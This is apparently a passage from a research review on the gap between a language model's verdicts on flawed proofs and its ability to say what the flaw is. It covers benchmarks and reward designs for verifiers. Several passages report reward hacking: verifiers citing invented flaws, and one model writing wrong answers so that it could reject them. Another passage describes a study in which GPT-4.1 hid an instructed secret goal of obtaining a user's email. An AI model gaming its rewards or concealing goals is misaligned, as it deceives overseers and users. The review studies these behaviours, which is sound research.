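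When models already had to explain the sound proofs correctly, also requiring them to diagnose the flawed ones correctly lowered GPT-4o's score over all 200 proofs by 28 percentage points. The drop was 11 points for o3, 8 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-5.2. Among Google's models, it was 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 for Gemini 3 Pro and zero, after rounding, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 98 per cent of the proofs and a fully correct justification for 93 per cent.

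A model can have a small loss without being good at diagnosis. GPT-4.1 lost only 4 points because it rarely rejected a flawed proof, so it had few diagnoses to get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected flawed proofs more often, and its result is the clearest evidence that the gap can close on a fixed task.

The strongest models had more trouble explaining why a sound proof was sound than diagnosing a flawed one. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 25 points when it had to explain sound proofs, and by only 3 more when it also had to diagnose the flaws. To explain a sound proof, a model must describe every rewrite in every step, while a diagnosis concerns one step. The models did worse on the task that required longer output, as one would expect if each further choice is another chance to go wrong.

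Part of the difficulty in stating a flaw was also in locating it. When models rejected a flawed proof but misdiagnosed it, the most common mistake for most of them was naming the wrong step. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had nearly equal verdicts, but in their explanations of sound proofs, GPT-5.2 made 8 mistakes about where in an expression a rewrite took place, while Gemini 3 Pro made 175.

Some evidence suggests that the gap reopens on harder material. Judging from the published figures, GPT-5.2 misdiagnosed about 15 per cent of the flawed formal proofs it rejected. In Kong and colleagues' study of undergraduate-level proofs in ordinary language, the newer GPT-5.5 gave the wrong location or reason for about 25 per cent of the invalid proofs it rejected. The two tests define a correct diagnosis differently, so the higher rate is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it.

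### Does the gap grow with length?

There is little evidence on the effect of solution length. On MR-Ben, models scored slightly lower on solutions with more steps. But that score combines judging whether a solution is correct, locating the error and explaining it, so it can fall with length even if the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it stays the same.

The subject mattered more than the length of the solution. Coding solutions averaged 32.5 lines and logic solutions 5.3 steps, yet GPT-4 Turbo's highest score was in coding (53.6) and its lowest was in logic (34.1). To isolate the effect of length, researchers could add correct steps around the error in a flawed solution and measure how the model's verdicts and its ability to locate the error change. They would also have to allow for chance, because a random guess is less likely to pick the right step in a longer solution.

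Getting better at solving problems does not necessarily make larger models better at finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models located errors in students' solutions less reliably than they solved the problems themselves. They did better when they also saw a corrected version of the student's own solution, and smaller models gained most from this. A corrected version that follows the student's approach makes the wrong step easier to spot. Perhaps larger models can more often work out such a comparison themselves.

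### Can a better prompt replace a larger model?

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested whether verifying proofs requires a large model. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. They scored each model by averaging the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models fell behind mainly by accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap in the proof with their own argument.

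The researchers then had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, name the right error in 140 flawed proofs. One successful prompt told the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was not trivial, so the model's habit of filling gaps helped it find them. For all but a handful of the proofs, at least one of the final 12 prompts led the model to the right error. With the same prompts, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B detected 137 errors, and about 85 per cent of its detections matched the known error. Qwen3.5-35B detected only 90.

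A threshold for objecting may also depend more on training than on size. In Zhang and Beheshti's test with pairs of clinical notes, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of UltraMedical both failed mostly by accepting the faulty note along with the correct one. The other 13 models failed mostly by rejecting both notes.

For verdicts, prompts made up for much of the difference in model size. Naik and colleagues combined 12 judgements from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, above the larger models they tested without combining judgements.

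The evidence about critiques is weaker. The search refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and a proof counted as a success if any of the 12 attempts named the known error. Some of these prompts also rejected more than a third of correct proofs. So, as in 2022, the critiques had help from an outside checker.

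## What does each explanation predict about training?

A prompt works only with the abilities that a model already has, while training can add new ones. The explanations for the verdict-critique gap disagree about how much training it would take to close the gap, and of what kind:

| If the gap exists because … | then training should … |
|---|---|
| critiques are rare in training text | close it with a modest number of critiques, even in subjects those critiques don't cover |
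| a critique is a harder output | narrow it steadily but leave a remainder |
| models judge without localisation | work better with labels for the position of the error than with further verdicts |
| judgements rest on features that have no words | produce fluent critiques that stay invalid, while verdicts remain accurate |
| the prompt or the output step is at fault | close it after very light tuning |

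The remainder in the second row arises because errors multiply. If a critique takes five decisions, training that raises the accuracy of each from 90 to 95 per cent narrows the gap only from 31 points to 18.

Some of these predictions are hard to test because a label for the position of an error carries more information than a verdict. For a solution with 16 steps, the label carries up to about four bits and the verdict at most one. Position labels could therefore help more whatever causes the gap, unless the model trained on verdicts gets several times as many solutions.

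The scarcity explanation and the prompt explanation also both predict that a small amount of training data should improve critiques a lot. But if critiques are too rare, the new examples have to teach the model how to find and describe real flaws, whereas if the model already knows how to do this, examples that merely show what a critique looks like should be enough.

Fluent but invalid critiques suggest that a model recognises flaws by features it can't put into words, but only if its training rewarded valid critiques. A model rewarded only for its verdicts may invent flaws because nothing in its training penalised that.

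### How DeepSeek trained a verifier to stop inventing issues

Most recent critics learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to review code. People compared critiques, often of code with planted bugs, and their preferences supplied the reward. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

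In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that penalises a model for inventing flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier trained to read a mathematical proof, describe any issues and give a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error. The researchers gathered 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs.

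At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to the mathematicians':

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|.

If the experts scored a proof 0, the verifier received a reward of 1 for also scoring it 0 and 0.5 for scoring it 0.5. It also had to follow a fixed format that included a summary of the issues, but the reward did not depend on whether those issues existed. Suppose a proof fails because line 4 divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that scores the proof 0 but cites a valid step in line 9 as the error receives the same reward as one that identifies the division.

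To remove this loophole, the researchers asked mathematicians to rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to give such ratings itself. An analysis gets 0 if all the issues it names are mistaken and 0.5 if some of them are. If they are all real it gets 1, or 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the issues. The new reward multiplies the two parts:

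reward = score reward × quality rating.

(The format requirement still applies.) The analysis that blames line 9 now earns nothing, even though its score is right.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

### Did the verifier already know the issues?

The verifier's critiques improved but its verdicts did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that the knowledge is present and the output step is at fault. On that view, the verifier could already identify the real issues and only lacked an incentive to state them.

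The meta-verifier produced both the 0.85 and the 0.96, and it also supplied the reward. Training therefore pushes the verifier towards whatever the meta-verifier accepts, including false complaints it misses. Shao and colleagues found that an automatic labelling process using meta-verification agreed well with experts, but they checked the scores it gave to proofs, not its ratings of analyses.

The rating also doesn't account for issues that the verifier misses. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that finds no defects, even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier that lists two real issues and one false one gets 0.5, and it can get 1 by leaving out the false one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier reporting fewer issues.

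On the other hand, the average may understate how much the critiques improved, because it includes analyses that name no issues. If half of the analyses named no issues and all of those got full marks, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

Finally, training may have taught the verifier something new. The researchers also trained it on the mathematicians' ratings of analyses, which showed which complaints were valid. The verifier may previously have scored proofs by overall impression, then learned from these ratings to find the faulty line without its scores becoming more accurate. In that case, the obstacle to stating flaws was locating them.

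Independent mathematicians could settle part of this by rating analyses from before and after the training. Researchers could also show the verifier from before the training a real issue and an invented one for the same proof. If it can tell them apart, it may only have needed to learn to apply that judgement to its own critiques. For now, the result is mainly evidence against wordless features, at least in proofs, since the critiques apparently did not stay invalid once training rewarded valid ones.

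### Rewarding a match with the expert's error

Kong and colleagues used a stricter reward when they trained a verifier for *AdvancedMathBench*. Their grading model sees an expert's account of each proof's errors, so the verifier loses credit for missed errors as well as invented ones. As in their tests of other models, both the step and the reason have to match the expert's. The reward has four levels:

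- 1 for a correct verdict that, if the proof is flawed, comes with all the relevant errors and no significant false complaints;
- 0.75 for finding the decisive error but missing lesser ones or adding a few false complaints;
- 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof with reasons that match the expert's poorly;
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

The researchers started from a model with 35 billion parameters and tested each stage of training on 94 proofs that it had not seen. The last column below is the percentage of invalid proofs rejected minus the percentage of valid proofs rejected:

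| Stage of training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 27.7 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.8 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 38.2 |
| More annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 36.6 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 58.4 |

Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts roughly doubled the improvement, from 5.1 points to 10.5. We would expect this if models need to learn where errors are, but the reward combined the error's position with the reason, so we can't tell which helped. The test was also small, and the model trained with the second reward caught fewer than five additional invalid proofs.

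The table shows that training on critiques can improve a model's verdicts, but because it covers only verdicts, it doesn't show whether the trained verifier named the right error more often.

Adding more annotated proofs mostly made the verifier stricter, because many of the new proofs were flawed. The largest gain came from about 1,200 correct proofs, which models had produced by repairing flawed ones following the experts' suggestions. These made up for a shortage of valid proofs in the training data. They may also have helped because a repaired proof resembles the flawed original in subject and style, which makes proxy cues less useful.

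### Do position labels help more than verdicts?

Rahman and colleagues came closer to isolating the position of the error by comparing ways of choosing training data for *ScalePRM*. A model checked each mathematical solution 16 times, marking every step as correct or incorrect and then giving a verdict. In one version, the researchers kept the checks whose verdict agreed with the majority, and in another they kept those whose marks agreed with the majority on every step.

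The verifier based on agreement about the verdict scored 66.6 at finding the first error, and the one based on agreement about the steps scored 67.5. A verifier trained on single checks scored 63.9. But both the verdict and step versions included marks for every step, so the experiment shows the effect of more reliable position labels, not the effect of using position labels instead of verdicts.

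Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained two models to judge whether a picture matches its description. They rewarded one version of each model for drawing a box around the faulty area, and another for writing an explanation that agreed with a reference. One model's verdict accuracy rose from 65.0 per cent to 66.1 with boxes and 66.2 with explanations. The other's rose from 65.4 per cent to 67.1 with boxes and 67.0 with explanations.

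The extra information in an explanation therefore did not improve the verdicts. This fits the localisation explanation, but the published comparison did not include a version given the same amount of further training on verdicts alone. The paper also does not report how many of the explanations were valid.

They also found a drawback in multiplying the rewards for verdict and critique, as DeepSeek did. If a model's verdicts are right 60 per cent of the time, a good box gets no reward in the other 40 per cent of cases, so the model learns to locate errors more slowly. When they trained verdicts and boxes as separate tasks, verdict accuracy rose further, to 66.8 and 68.0 per cent. The models also got better at finding objects in ordinary photographs.

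### Judging a critique by the revision it leads to

Expert annotations are expensive, so many researchers judge a critique by its effect on the answer. The same model or a second one revises the answer using the critique, and the critic receives a reward if the revision is correct.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this reward alone produces poor critics. When the reward depended only on whether the revision was correct, the critic became too cautious, and wrong answers often stayed wrong. With extra credit for correcting wrong answers, the critic demanded more changes, which made correct answers wrong. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

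The researchers therefore trained the critic on verdicts first, then added the reward for revisions while still rewarding correct verdicts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02 per cent on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70 per cent on others. Learning to write useful critiques evidently doesn't guarantee good verdicts, which is a problem for any account in which the two always improve together.

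Rewarding only verdicts, by contrast, has the loophole that DeepSeek identified. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even random guesses are right half the time, so the reward reinforces many critiques with faulty reasoning. Adding a reward for successful revisions improved both the model's verdicts and its own answers to maths problems.

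They also found another loophole in a version where a model wrote answers and then judged them, but only its judgements affected its training. The model apparently learned to write wrong answers and reject them all. Its verdicts were then nearly always right, but it had learned nothing about finding errors.

A successful revision is only indirect evidence of a valid critique. A critic can get full credit by solving the problem and writing down the solution, without saying what was wrong. A good solver may also correct its answer despite a useless critique.

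### Does critique training carry over to new subjects?

Some models need examples before they can write usable critiques. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), the base model wrote almost no critiques that met the requirements and had to be fine-tuned on critique data first. Yang and colleagues had the same problem and used 1,339 critiques from GPT-5 to get their models started. That is a modest number, as the scarcity explanation predicts. But part of the problem was that the base models did not follow the requested format, and a few examples can fix that without teaching a model to find flaws.

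The scarcity explanation also predicts that the benefits will carry over to new subjects, and several studies have found that they do to some extent:

- *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained a critic on Python code only. Its advice then helped two coding agents with 300 tasks in nine other programming languages. Each agent solved 2 percentage points more of them, or about six tasks.
- *RefCritic* (2025) trained a critic on mathematics. In code, a model solved 51.0 per cent of the problems without a critic, 52.4 with an untrained critic and 54.1 with the trained one. On science questions the figures were 58.7, 57.7 and 59.3.
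- *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a model partly on critiques of code. Its average score on logic puzzles was 6.1 points higher than the base model's and 4 points higher than that of a version trained only to write code.
- *CritICL* (2026) put critiques of past mistakes into the prompt instead of training on them. Critiques from the same subject helped most, but critiques from mathematics retained some value for science questions and vice versa. The researchers suggest that skipped steps and unfounded assumptions occur in every subject, whereas wrong formulas are specific to one.

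All four studies counted correct answers or solved tasks rather than valid critiques. A model can solve more puzzles because training improved its general reasoning, and a coding agent can benefit from a suggestion to rerun the tests, even though that suggestion names no flaw. The gains outside the original subject are also mostly small. They give the scarcity explanation some support, but Saunders and colleagues' models still had a gap between recognising and stating flaws in summaries after training on more than 15,000 critiques of summaries.

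### Training models to report their own faults

The best evidence that light tuning can be enough comes from work on honesty. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. They wrote 385 factual questions and used each in two conversations, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. In both, a user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

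They then gave the model long tasks with a goal, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the goal secret. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having such a goal when asked directly. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no secret goal, it confessed to one at most 1 per cent of the time. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

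The training conversations contained only admissions that an answer was true or false, yet the model also began describing its goals. So training on something like verdicts can lead a model to produce something like critiques. But the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model certainly had the information and only had to stop hiding it. A critic that blames the wrong line of a proof usually hasn't been told to hide the right one. The experiment shows that a little tuning can be enough to make a model willing to report a fault, but it doesn't show how much tuning is needed to make a model able to report one.

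One case in DeepSeek's work on proofs may involve both. When the model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them in the same reply, it tended to call them correct, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek had started training this model from a copy of the verifier, so the model probably had some ability to find such flaws but was not using it.

They changed the reward to

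0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × reward for the self-assessment.

A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it now receives a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives 0. A sound proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. After training, the model could usually pick out its better proofs, and Shao and colleagues report that it typically identified the genuine issues when it failed to solve a problem. But this took full reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that light tuning would have worked.

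*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to comment on each step of its reasoning. The model detected 31.6 per cent of its wrong steps without a reward for these comments and 57.3 per cent with one. The published F1 scores imply that its accuracy on correct steps fell only from about 87 to 82 per cent, so the improvement did not come merely from flagging more steps. These figures measure verdicts on single steps, so they show that models can learn to locate their errors better, but not that they can explain them.

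### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies changes only the kind of critique training while keeping everything else the same. To do so, researchers could train one model on verdicts until it stops improving, and then make several copies. All the copies would see the same answers, half of them flawed and half corrected versions of the flawed ones. Each would continue to practise verdicts, and the researchers would compare the copies only at points where their verdicts were equally accurate. The copies would differ in their additional training:

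- One gets further verdicts, on enough extra answers to match the information in the position labels.
- One gets labels for the position of each error.
- Several get complete critiques, in amounts of 200, 2,000 and 20,000.
- One gets 200 critiques of trivial flaws, such as planted spelling mistakes, which show the form of a critique but teach little about finding difficult errors.
- One gets a reward based on its own judgement of whether its critiques are valid, so that no outside information about the flaws comes in.

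The last of these has a precedent in work on the generation-verification gap. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank possible answers in the same order as their own yes/no judgements, correcting for the fact that some valid answers are unusual. After training, the models' probabilities of writing each answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, and their yes/no judgements did not get worse. The training also used some labelled answers, which a test for critiques would have to leave out.

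The main measure would be the share of flawed answers for which each copy writes a valid critique, in subjects not covered in training. Experts would have to judge the critiques. They should have had no part in the training, and any model that supplied the rewards should have no part in the testing. With 1,000 flawed answers per copy, a difference of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

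When a problem has a known final answer, the position of an error can be checked without experts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) has a model continue a solution many times from just before the suspected step and from just after it. If 60 per cent of the continuations reach the correct answer without the step and only 10 per cent do with it, the step is probably the error. This method can't show whether the critic gave the right reason.

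The explanations predict different results:

- If the prompt or output step is at fault, the copy trained on trivial flaws or the one that judges its own critiques should do about as well as those trained on thousands of real critiques.
- If critiques are too rare in training text, trivial flaws should help little, but 2,000 real critiques should nearly close the gap, even in new subjects.
- If localisation is the obstacle, position labels should achieve most of what complete critiques do, and more than the matching amount of verdicts.
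- If critiques are a harder output, validity should keep rising up to 20,000 critiques, with a remaining gap that is largest for critiques that require many separate decisions.
- If judgements rest on features that have no words, all the copies should write fluent critiques that are often invalid, even though they still tell the flawed answers from the corrected ones.

The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because too little training could also produce it. If the copy trained on 20,000 critiques did no better than the one trained on 2,000, too little training would be a less likely explanation.
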